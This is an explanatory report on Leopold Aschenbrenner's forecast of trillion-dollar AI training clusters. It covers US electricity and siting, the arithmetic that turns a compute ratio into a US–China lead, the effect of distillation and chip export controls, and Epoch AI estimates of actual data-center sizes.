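# Trillion-dollar training clusters, domestic power and data-center location as sources of an AI lead

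## Aschenbrenner's argument and the units it is stated in

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers. A set of chips networked closely enough to train one model is called a training cluster, and the few largest in the world at a given time are called frontier clusters. The biggest now use as much electricity as a city, so the companies that build them, most of them American, have to find power as well as chips. Building them therefore involves power plants, permits and foreign policy as well as computing. The questions are whether the United States can keep a lead in AI by building the largest clusters, whether it can generate the electricity for them, and how much it matters if some of them are abroad.

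The best-known case for building very large training clusters in the United States is *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) published himself on 4 June 2024. It is 165 pages long, according to Fortune (2025). Aschenbrenner was born in Germany and finished at the top of his class at Columbia University at nineteen, according to Mint's *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*. He worked at the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in 2023 joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems aligned with human aims. OpenAI fired him in 2024 over an alleged leak of confidential information. He disputes that account and says he was pressing the company on security.

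Aschenbrenner's series argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive by 2027, that much stronger systems would follow within a few years, and that the American government would end up running the effort. By AGI he means a system able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

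He also has a financial stake in the buildout. *V. Parting Thoughts*, the closing essay of Situational Awareness, mentions his leveraged bet on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023, and after publication he founded a hedge fund named after the essays. Goldman's *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (2026) described its bets on electricity suppliers and Bitcoin miners. Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026) reported that the fund grew to $45 billion and nearly collapsed in July 2026, when a fall in chip stocks left it with about $10 billion. It has since bought back into the market. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) lists its holdings at the end of September, which included several data-center companies and call options on Bloom Energy, a maker of fuel cells.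 He founded the fund after publishing the essays, so his investments seem to have followed his beliefs, but he has had a financial interest throughout.

### The premises

The argument about clusters and power is in Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, though it leans on other chapters at both ends. Aschenbrenner does not number his steps. In order, they run like this:

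1. Bigger clusters make better models. In Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* he claims that every tenfold rise in "effective compute", meaning raw computing work multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, brings a predictable improvement. The country with the largest clusters should then have an edge in models. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, and he wants one of about two years, not two months, so that the leader can afford to slow down for safety.
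2. The largest cluster grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 0.5 OOM is a factor of about 3.2. That compounds to a hundredfold in four years.
3. Electric power becomes the tightest constraint. Companies were willing to spend, and AI chips took up less than a tenth of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of them. American electricity generation, on the other hand, had grown barely 5 percent in a decade, and long contracts already tied up most of what there was.
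4. The United States can supply the power, mainly by burning its own natural gas. On his account, climate pledges and slow permits stand in the way, and a shortage of fuel does not.
5. Clusters abroad, above all in the Gulf monarchies, invite theft of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who copies them can run), seizure of the site, and blackmail with the threat of either.
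6. So the clusters must be built in America or in close democratic allies.

The third and fourth steps depend on each other. Power has to be scarce enough in the United States to push companies toward the Gulf, or they would not need persuading to stay. But the scarcity has to come from rules that Washington could change. If it were physical, requiring companies to build in the United States would mean smaller clusters and, by the first step, worse models. The argument therefore works best if American power is hard to get but a determined government could get it, and much of the evidence from the two and a half years since bears on whether that has been true.

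In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the whole United States possessed, and might outbuild it. The mobilization he calls for is partly meant to keep the United States from falling behind.

Aschenbrenner's claim that power at a single location is the problem also depends on the assumption that a training run has to happen at one site, which he does not defend. He concedes in a footnote that spreading the load over a hundred sites would make things much easier, and calls this a key uncertainty.

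Aschenbrenner's siting rule covers only data centers. He was content for new chip factories to be built in Japan and South Korea because he thought foreign chip production was like having uranium deposits abroad, while a foreign AGI data center was like having the warheads built and stored there. Few people now state the matter so absolutely. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with one about which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions.

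### The forecast table

Chips differ in speed, so Aschenbrenner measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip when he wrote) that would match it. His forecast for the largest training cluster starts from the one that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022.

| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | His comparison |
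|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | starting point | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | +1 OOM | about 100,000 | billions | about 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | +2 OOMs | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW | the Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | +3 OOMs | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
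| 2030 | +4 OOMs | about 100 million | $1 trillion or more | about 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The 2024 and 2026 rows have now come due. Each column rests on its own assumptions, and they are not equally solid.

Public estimates put GPT-4's cluster at about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. An H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. Aschenbrenner rejects the often-quoted cost of $100 million, which covers only renting the chips for the training run. He points out that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and that the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. He instead estimates the cost of the whole cluster in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at a dollar an hour for two to three years costs between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000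 H100s at $25,000 each costs $250 million, and chips are about half the cost of a cluster, so the total is about $500 million.

The growth rate comes from estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Over about fifteen years, the computation used to train leading models rose by roughly 0.5 OOM a year. Growth was faster in the latest stretch, with GPT-4 using 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 had four years earlier. Aschenbrenner treats part of that increase as a one-off, because GPT-3 could expand into an existing data center, while GPT-4 needed a new one. But Epoch measured the total computation in a training run, which a developer can also increase by running the same chips for longer. The trend applies to cluster size only if runs keep lasting about as long as they did.

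The trillion-dollar figure depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. At 2022 prices, a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumes that each dollar buys about 35 percent more computing every year. At that rate, the cost would fall to a little over $800 billion after six years and about $450 billion after eight, so "$1T+" is toward the high end of what this assumption implies. He argues that the cost could be higher because a buyer on this scale has to pay for new power plants up front.

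The power column matters most for the rest of the argument. It assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every row, although that ratio should fall as newer chips do more work per watt. One of Aschenbrenner's own examples, a rumoured cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents on 1 GW, works out at about 700 watts each. He answers that if efficiency jumped, companies would use the same power and get more computing out of it. The column is therefore partly a forecast of how much power companies will want, and a real cluster can match his figure for chips in a given year but fall well short of his figure for power.

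Aschenbrenner also forecasts total AI investment worldwide, which readers easily confuse with his forecast for the largest training cluster. Worldwide investment grows more slowly, doubling each year from about $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030, when AI would need as much power as the United States generates today. Most of the chips would do inference, the running of finished models for users. Meta, for example, was buying 350,000 H100s, but only about 45,000 of its chips were in its largest training clusters. A company's chip orders or capital expenditure (capex, its spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants) are therefore a poor guide to the size of its biggest cluster.

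### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and what counts as capacity

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate of energy use, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of energy. A 100 GW cluster running all year (8,760 hours) uses 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 gigawatt-hours, or 876 TWh. Aschenbrenner compares this with American electricity production of about 4,250 TWh a year, of which it is 20.6 percent.

US electricity generation has barely changed. The US Energy Information Administration's (EIA's) *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026) puts the power sector's generation at about 4,260 TWh for 2025, and the November edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts almost 4,390 TWh for 2026. A 100 GW cluster running at full power all year would use just under 20 percent of the 2026 total, so "about a fifth" still holds. On the same assumption,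 a 1 GW cluster would use 8.76 TWh a year, about 0.2 percent of the total, and a 10 GW cluster would use 87.6 TWh, close to what Washington State consumes. A 100 GW cluster that averaged 80 percent of its maximum would use about 700 TWh.

IT power, which the computing hardware needs, also differs from facility power, which the whole site needs once cooling and electrical losses are included. At peak, facility power is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, so a data center with 1 GW of computing hardware may need 1.4 GW from the grid or from on-site power plants, which can run without waiting for a grid connection. Companies often announce a number of gigawatts without specifying which kind they mean. The gap is wider for a single chip, since an H100 draws 700 watts alone but about 1,400 with networking, storage and cooling, according to an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. At 1,400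 watts each, 100 GW would run about 71 million H100s, not the 100 million in the table, because the table's one-kilowatt rule already includes some future gain in efficiency.

Figures in gigawatts may include capacity that does not exist yet. Announced capacity is what a company says it will build, contracted capacity is what it has signed for, and operating capacity is what can draw power today. One project can pass through all three stages, so adding them together can count the same project more than once. Comparing one country's announced capacity with another's operating capacity favors the first country.

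To show that the buildout was already happening, Aschenbrenner listed together Meta's purchase of 350,000 chips, Amazon's purchase of a 1 GW campus next to a nuclear plant, and two plans reported second-hand, the Kuwait rumour and press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a $100 billion cluster for 2028. These were decent evidence of intent in June 2024, but none was a gigawatt cluster in operation.

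### His own caveats

Aschenbrenner calls these "just very rough numbers" and says it would be well within the error bars if a trillion dollars bought 4.5 OOMs of growth instead of four, which is three times as much computing. In the closing essay he writes that he almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. Within two months of publication, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that his case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself says the case could fail if developers run short of good training text and progress stalls.

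Aschenbrenner puts the most important caveat here in parentheses. He thinks it "pretty likely" that a cluster of about $100 billion, or less, will be enough for AGI. That is the low end of the 2028 row in his table, at roughly 10 GW or less, or about 2 percent of American electricity. The 100 GW cluster, which would need hundreds of power plants, is for training and running superintelligence afterwards, or for reaching AGI if that turns out to be harder than he expects. He also doubts that spending can go much beyond a trillion dollars per cluster, since that is near the limit of what companies and the economy can bear.

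Someone could accept Aschenbrenner's timeline for AGI and still doubt that the country needs a cluster that uses a fifth of its electricity. His case for going from the smaller cluster to the larger one relies on the claim that having the most computing power "will probably still really matter" after AGI arrives, which he covers in one sentence of the cluster chapter.

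## How more computing power is supposed to become a lead

Getting from a power plant to the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wants takes several steps.

A developer can run only as many chips as it has and can supply with electricity. Suppose a company owns two million H100-equivalents but has only one gigawatt of power. At Aschenbrenner's figure of one kilowatt per chip, it can run one million of them, and the rest sit idle. A second gigawatt would double its computing power, but would add none for a company already running every chip it could buy.

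Developers use computing power to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Researchers run experiments to find out which ideas work, and these take up a lot of chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that leading AI companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve current ones to the public. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on computing as on staff. The group also modelled a laboratory in which AI systems supplied a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human. Progress sped up by a factor of only 25, because the researchers had to share the same chips. This is only a model, but it gives some reason to doubt that talent can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

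A country short of chips can still produce an impressive model. Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips for one good run, but it then has fewer left for experiments and customers. The standard example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. Early reports put its training budget at $6 million, while later analysis cited by the AI Futures Project put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion.

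The last step links computing power to capability. If each tenfold increase in computing power brings the same improvement, as Aschenbrenner holds, a developer with ten times its rival's computing power is one such improvement ahead, and a developer with a hundred times as much is two ahead. Expressing that lead in time also requires knowing how quickly the rival is advancing.

### Converting a ratio into months

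If the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower, the follower reaches the leader's present position once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. If that grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the time it takes is:

lead in years = log10(R) / g

This assumes that the two sides' algorithms are equally good today and that both sides devote the same share of their chips to their best models.

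Take a 16-fold advantage. The logarithm of 16 is about 1.2. If the follower's hardware grows by 0.5 OOM a year and nothing else improves, the lead is 1.2 / 0.5, or about 2.4 years. But algorithms improve too, and Aschenbrenner estimates that they add roughly another 0.5 OOM a year. The follower's effective compute then grows tenfold every year and the lead is 1.2 years, a little over 14 months. The same arithmetic for other values gives:

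| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lead if follower grows 0.5 OOM a year | Lead at 1 OOM a year | Lead at 1.5 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 5 times | 17 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 29 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 100 times | 48 months | 24 months | 16 months |

Aschenbrenner's two-year lead would require a hundredfold advantage if progress runs at one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, doubling America's computing power while China's stayed on its course would add less than four months to the lead.

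Estimates of the ratio vary widely. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, a ratio of five. The Institute for Progress put the American advantage at about tenfold in August 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also used tenfold, in 2025, and equated it with a lead of one to two years, which is what the formula gives for growth between 0.5 and 1 OOM a year. These disagreements have a limited effect on the estimated lead because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Going from five times to 16 times adds only about six months.

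Errors in the growth rate matter more, because the lead is inversely proportional to it. The Institute for Progress says that training efficiency, broadly defined, may be improving at least tenfold (1 OOM) a year. Adding 0.5 OOM of hardware growth gives 1.5 OOM a year, which would make a 16-fold advantage worth under ten months. But China's hardware may be growing more slowly than 0.5 OOM a year. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) summarises an October analysis by the institute in which the computing power China can access rises from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later. That is growth of under 0.3 OOM, and adding 0.5 OOM from algorithms would make the lead about 18 months. So a range of ten to 18 months seems defensible for a 16-fold advantage.

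Faster progress also shortens the lead that a given advantage in computing power provides, because the follower covers the same distance sooner. If AI systems speed up AI research on both sides, the lead would shrink to fewer months even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same, though each remaining month might matter more.

### How much of the lead distillation gives back

The Institute for Progress has made a similar estimate for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, reports that the institute started from the top American labs' access to roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. The institute then used the past relationship between computing power and capability to derive a lead of about 13 months. Live Trading News adds that the institute measured capability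 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimate implies growth of 1.1 OOM a year, so it is very close to the formula's 14 months.

The institute then estimated that Chinese developers win back about 6.5 months of that lead, or half, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It calibrated the figure against evidence that ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1. In the formula, halving the lead means taking the square root of the ratio. A 16-fold advantage with distillation therefore gives the same lead as a fourfold advantage without it, so distillation helps Chinese labs as much as quadrupling their chips would.

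The institute's own August report gives somewhat different numbers, with a tenfold advantage in computing power and an actual lead of about eight months. It says that countering distillation could add about seven more months, a figure it attributes to an American industry estimate. Ten times the computing power would then give a lead of 15 months, which implies growth of only 0.8 OOM a year. In both versions distillation removes about half of the lead, but the industry behind the August figure has an interest in a high estimate.

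The result fits the measured gap. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. But the match is only weak confirmation, because a different growth rate would fit as well. At 1.5 OOM a year, the 16-fold advantage produces a lead of under ten months, which distillation has to shorten by only about three. Epoch also measures something slightly different, since it dates models by public release. An estimate published by ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months.

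Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a finished one, works so well now because it lets a follower skip much of the reinforcement learning that developers do after a model has learned from text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. American firms now use more than half of their computing power for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

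But distillation still takes chips. The Institute for Progress argues that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to its American teacher, the less it can gain, so a larger American advantage in computing power should weaken distillation. Distillation also makes it hard to get ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI lab from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap, and that truly surpassing the leader that way would be difficult.

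ChinaTalk's author suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one way of following. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments for much less than the leader paid. It can also hire people who know the methods, and its researchers can learn from papers or from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release.

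Open publication does not necessarily narrow the gap. Epoch points out that if an algorithm doubles what both sides get from their chips, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. The ratio shrinks only when the follower gains more than the leader. Distillation may often help the follower more, because the leader has no stronger model to copy, but each side can learn from the other's published research. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that Chinese labs usually describe their methods in detailed papers, and that the American coding company Cursor built a model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

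Graylin also makes a more basic objection. He says the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington kept tightening its chip controls. If he were right, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that more computing power produces a lead. But he cites no measurement of the gap, and much of his evidence concerns which models people use, which depends heavily on price. Epoch's seven-month average is better grounded, though the wide range of four to 14 months suggests that computing power is far from the only thing that determines the gap.

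Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened their defences, which may soon provide a better test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that it has cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation is worth half the lead, the gap should grow noticeably over the next year. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reported in November 2026 that the gap could reach nine months. The effect could also be small, because attackers may find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk notes that hiding a model's reasoning does not hide the code it writes or the actions it takes, and coding is where Chinese labs seem to have copied most.

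### Whose computing power it is

No American developer has all of the country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the best supplied, had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power and did not use all of it for AI. It estimated OpenAI's share at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. A model benefits only from the computing power that one project can bring together, so a country with a smaller total could catch up by pooling it.

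In the group's scenario, China starts to concentrate its chips in 2026 and puts 10 of its 15 percentage points of the world total into a single national effort. American chips stay scattered, and the leading company holds 15 to 20 percent of the world total. A national advantage of five to one therefore shrinks to between 1.5 and two to one for the leading project. At a pace of one order of magnitude a year, that gives a lead of two to four months, and at half an order of magnitude, four to seven. The scenario's lead of three to six months is in about the same range. The group considers these assumptions conservative, since China pools nearly all its chips and the United States almost none.

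China does not seem to have pooled its computing power. Graylin, writing in 2026, describes Chinese labs as fierce commercial rivals, which is hard to reconcile with a single national project. According to the Hindustan Times article, America's tech giants each have more computing power than all their Chinese competitors combined. If so, the United States can lead without pooling, but the possibility that China could pool still weakens the argument for building more. A new American campus increases the lead only if it goes to the leading company or to one that overtakes it. Otherwise it strengthens a domestic competitor without increasing the lead over China. Even within one company, total computing power helps a training run only to the extent that the chips can work together, which depends on whether a run can span several sites.

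### Chips or electricity

A lead depends on the ratio of one country's computing power to the other's, so China's limits matter as much as those of the United States. China is currently limited mostly by chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

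The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) suggest that poor chips hold the site back more than scarce power does. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. That is twice what Aschenbrenner allowed, even before cooling. By early 2028, Epoch projects 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW, so Huawei would double the power for only about three-quarters more computing.

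Horinger is only one site, so it understates the computing power Chinese developers can use. They also rent American chips abroad. The Institute for Progress cites a White House claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, which China's embassy has called unfounded.

The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

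Electricity does not appear to be China's main constraint, because extra chips would still help it considerably. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, and let it build some of the world's largest AI data centers. The recent tightening of American rules on renting chips to Chinese customers provides some further evidence. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the developer Zhipu delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centers in the region now have spare capacity.

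The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States and its suppliers make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but have access to only ten times as much because of approved sales, smuggling, loopholes in chip manufacturing and overseas rental. In the formula, at 1 OOM a year, the difference between a 50- to 100-fold advantage and a tenfold one amounts to eight to 12 months of lead. Doubling American computing power would take an enormous construction program and add less than four months. On these numbers, chip exports matter more than power plants for the lead over China.

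The argument for power is stronger for the years after 2028. The AI Futures Project treated energy needs as "downstream" of chip needs and expected the United States to find enough electricity through 2027 and 2028. It conceded that a slower timeline, with the decisive years in the 2030s, would favor China. In a comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters gives China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, while American companies would be running into power shortages that China would not face.

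Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. China also has ample electricity. It generated more than twice as much as the United States last year, according to the Institute for Progress, and added more than 430 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025.

Better chips would ease an American power shortage but not end it. When electricity is the limit, computing power is the number of watts multiplied by the computing each watt delivers, and Nvidia's advantage in computing per watt looks likely to last. Epoch expects Nvidia's chips to deliver nearly three times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and nine times as much in 2028. Although this doesn't measure computing per watt, it suggests that Huawei's chips are falling further behind even as the company makes more of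 them.

If American companies could power only half the chips they owned, a 16-fold advantage would fall to eightfold, and at 1 OOM a year the lead would shrink from about 14 months to 11. That assumes the other half would stay idle. But the owners would have a strong incentive to send those chips wherever there was power, and the effect on the lead would depend on who got to use them. If they all went to Chinese developers, the two sides would be about level.

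## Forecast and actual sizes of the largest clusters

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 has held up well. He expected the largest training cluster to have about one million H100-equivalents, draw about 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI now estimates that the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power. His forecast for 2024 also held up, but this is less impressive because he published it in June 2024, when Meta was already buying 350,000 H100s. The projects now under construction fall short of his 2028 forecast by about half for chips and by much more for power.

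| | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 forecast | about 100,000 | about 100 MW | billions |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW (IT) | about $5 billion |
| 2026 forecast | about 1 million | about 1 GW | tens of billions |
| Colossus 2, latest estimate | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW (IT) | about $47 billion |
| 2028 forecast | about 10 million | about 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
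| Fairwater Wisconsin, projected for May 2028 | 4.5 million | 2,263 MW (IT) | $86 billion |
| Stargate New Mexico, projected for end of 2028 | 5.1 million | 1,750 MW (IT) | $66 billion |

The cost of each Colossus site is its power multiplied by Epoch's standard $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Aschenbrenner's power figures are closer to facility power because he started from an estimate that included cooling. Colossus 2 probably needs about 1.7 GW at peak, including cooling and losses, so it has exceeded his power figure by a wider margin than his chip figure.

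### How Epoch measures a site

Companies rarely publish these numbers, so Epoch AI estimates them from outside evidence, as its *Methodology* explains. Researchers find candidate sites in news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They can tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its outdoor cooling units, rows of diesel backup generators and nearby electrical substation. A series of images shows when the builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install the cooling. Diesel generators also need an air quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity, and sometimes includes a plan of the whole campus.

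Epoch then estimates power in one of two ways. If it knows which chips a site has, it multiplies their number by the server power per chip and adds 14 percent for other equipment. It can do this for Colossus 2 because SpaceX described the chips in the filing for its stock market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists batches of chips with 210, 220 and at least 400 MW of server power, all running by June 2026. These add up to 830 MW, and the extra 14 percent brings the total to 946 MW, Epoch's estimate for the summer.

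When Epoch doesn't know which chips a data center uses, it counts the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity has to roughly match the chips' power use. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove, based on the size of the unit and its fans. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit states how much water the towers can handle, which converts to almost exactly the same figure. To convert power to H100-equivalents, Epoch assumes a data center holds the chips its owner was most likely installing at the time.

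Estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment can produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much. The method is also hard to apply at New Carlisle, the Indiana campus where Amazon runs chips for Anthropic, because Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the newest buildings there with a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete, plus some months for unfinished equipment. One useful outside check came in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fit the seven buildings Epoch had counted as finished.

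Epoch estimates that about 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle, listed at 1,037 MW, could therefore be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 MW, with about a one in five chance that the true figure is outside that range. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second. The order has since reversed, but the margin of error is wide enough that either could be larger. This uncertainty matters much less for testing Aschenbrenner's forecast, because successive rows of his forecast are a factor of ten apart and an error of a factor of 1.4 equals about three and a half months of growth at his rate.

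Epoch could also have missed a site. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. But it looks for the largest sites first, so it is unlikely to have missed a bigger one in the United States. It is less sure about other countries.

A more serious problem is that Epoch measures data centers, while Aschenbrenner forecast training clusters. SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so perhaps no single developer has a million H100-equivalents there for one model. The best match for his 2026 row is probably Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, it reached 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and 824 MW on 1 November. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the site it uses for one training run. Average use is also below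 capacity, since data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of the power they can draw.

### How fast the record has grown

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, or 0.52 orders of magnitude (OOM), close to the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner assumed. The data are too uncertain to support so close a match. Epoch fitted its trend to ten records, and when it varied them at random to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year (0.36 to 0.71 OOM).

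Growth was slower over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and finds that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 OOM, and 2.7 times a year among those owned by companies. The computation used in the largest training runs grew four to five times a year, so part of that growth must have come from elsewhere, such as longer runs. Aschenbrenner's rate, which he took from training runs, was therefore somewhat too fast for clusters on the evidence available in 2024, but companies have since sped up enough to match it.

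Power has grown more slowly than in Aschenbrenner's table, where power and chips both grow tenfold every two years. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at one site doubles every ten months, a 2.3-fold (0.36 OOM) increase per year, so a tenfold increase takes almost three years. At that rate, starting from Colossus 2, the largest site would reach 10 GW in 2029 and 100 GW in 2031 or 2032.

The gap between the two rates is about 0.16 OOM a year, so each watt does roughly 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before. Pilz and colleagues measured growth of 1.34 times a year for the earlier period and attributed almost all of it to more efficient chips.

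### What the 2028 projects add up to

Epoch AI lists a future site only when construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished. The largest listed site by computing capacity is a campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI near Santa Teresa. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* forecasts that it will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. The largest by power is Microsoft's campus at Mount Pleasant, for which Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* forecasts 2,263 MW in May 2028. Epoch AI also expects a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, to reach 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028.

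That is about half the 10 million chips Aschenbrenner forecast, which puts the builders about seven months behind him at the growth rate he assumed. Even Fairwater would need only about 2.7 GW with cooling, which is just over a quarter of his power figure and more than a year behind it. Its $86 billion cost is also below the "hundreds of billions" he forecast.

Growth in computing capacity will probably pause before then. Epoch wrote in June that no site would have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the record to return to trend around the start of 2028, when two very large sites, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were due. That now looks less likely. In October Epoch cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. If the recent trend continued, the record in April 2028 would be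 between 4.8 million and 11 million, but Hyperion, the largest site due by then, is projected to have 4.1 million.

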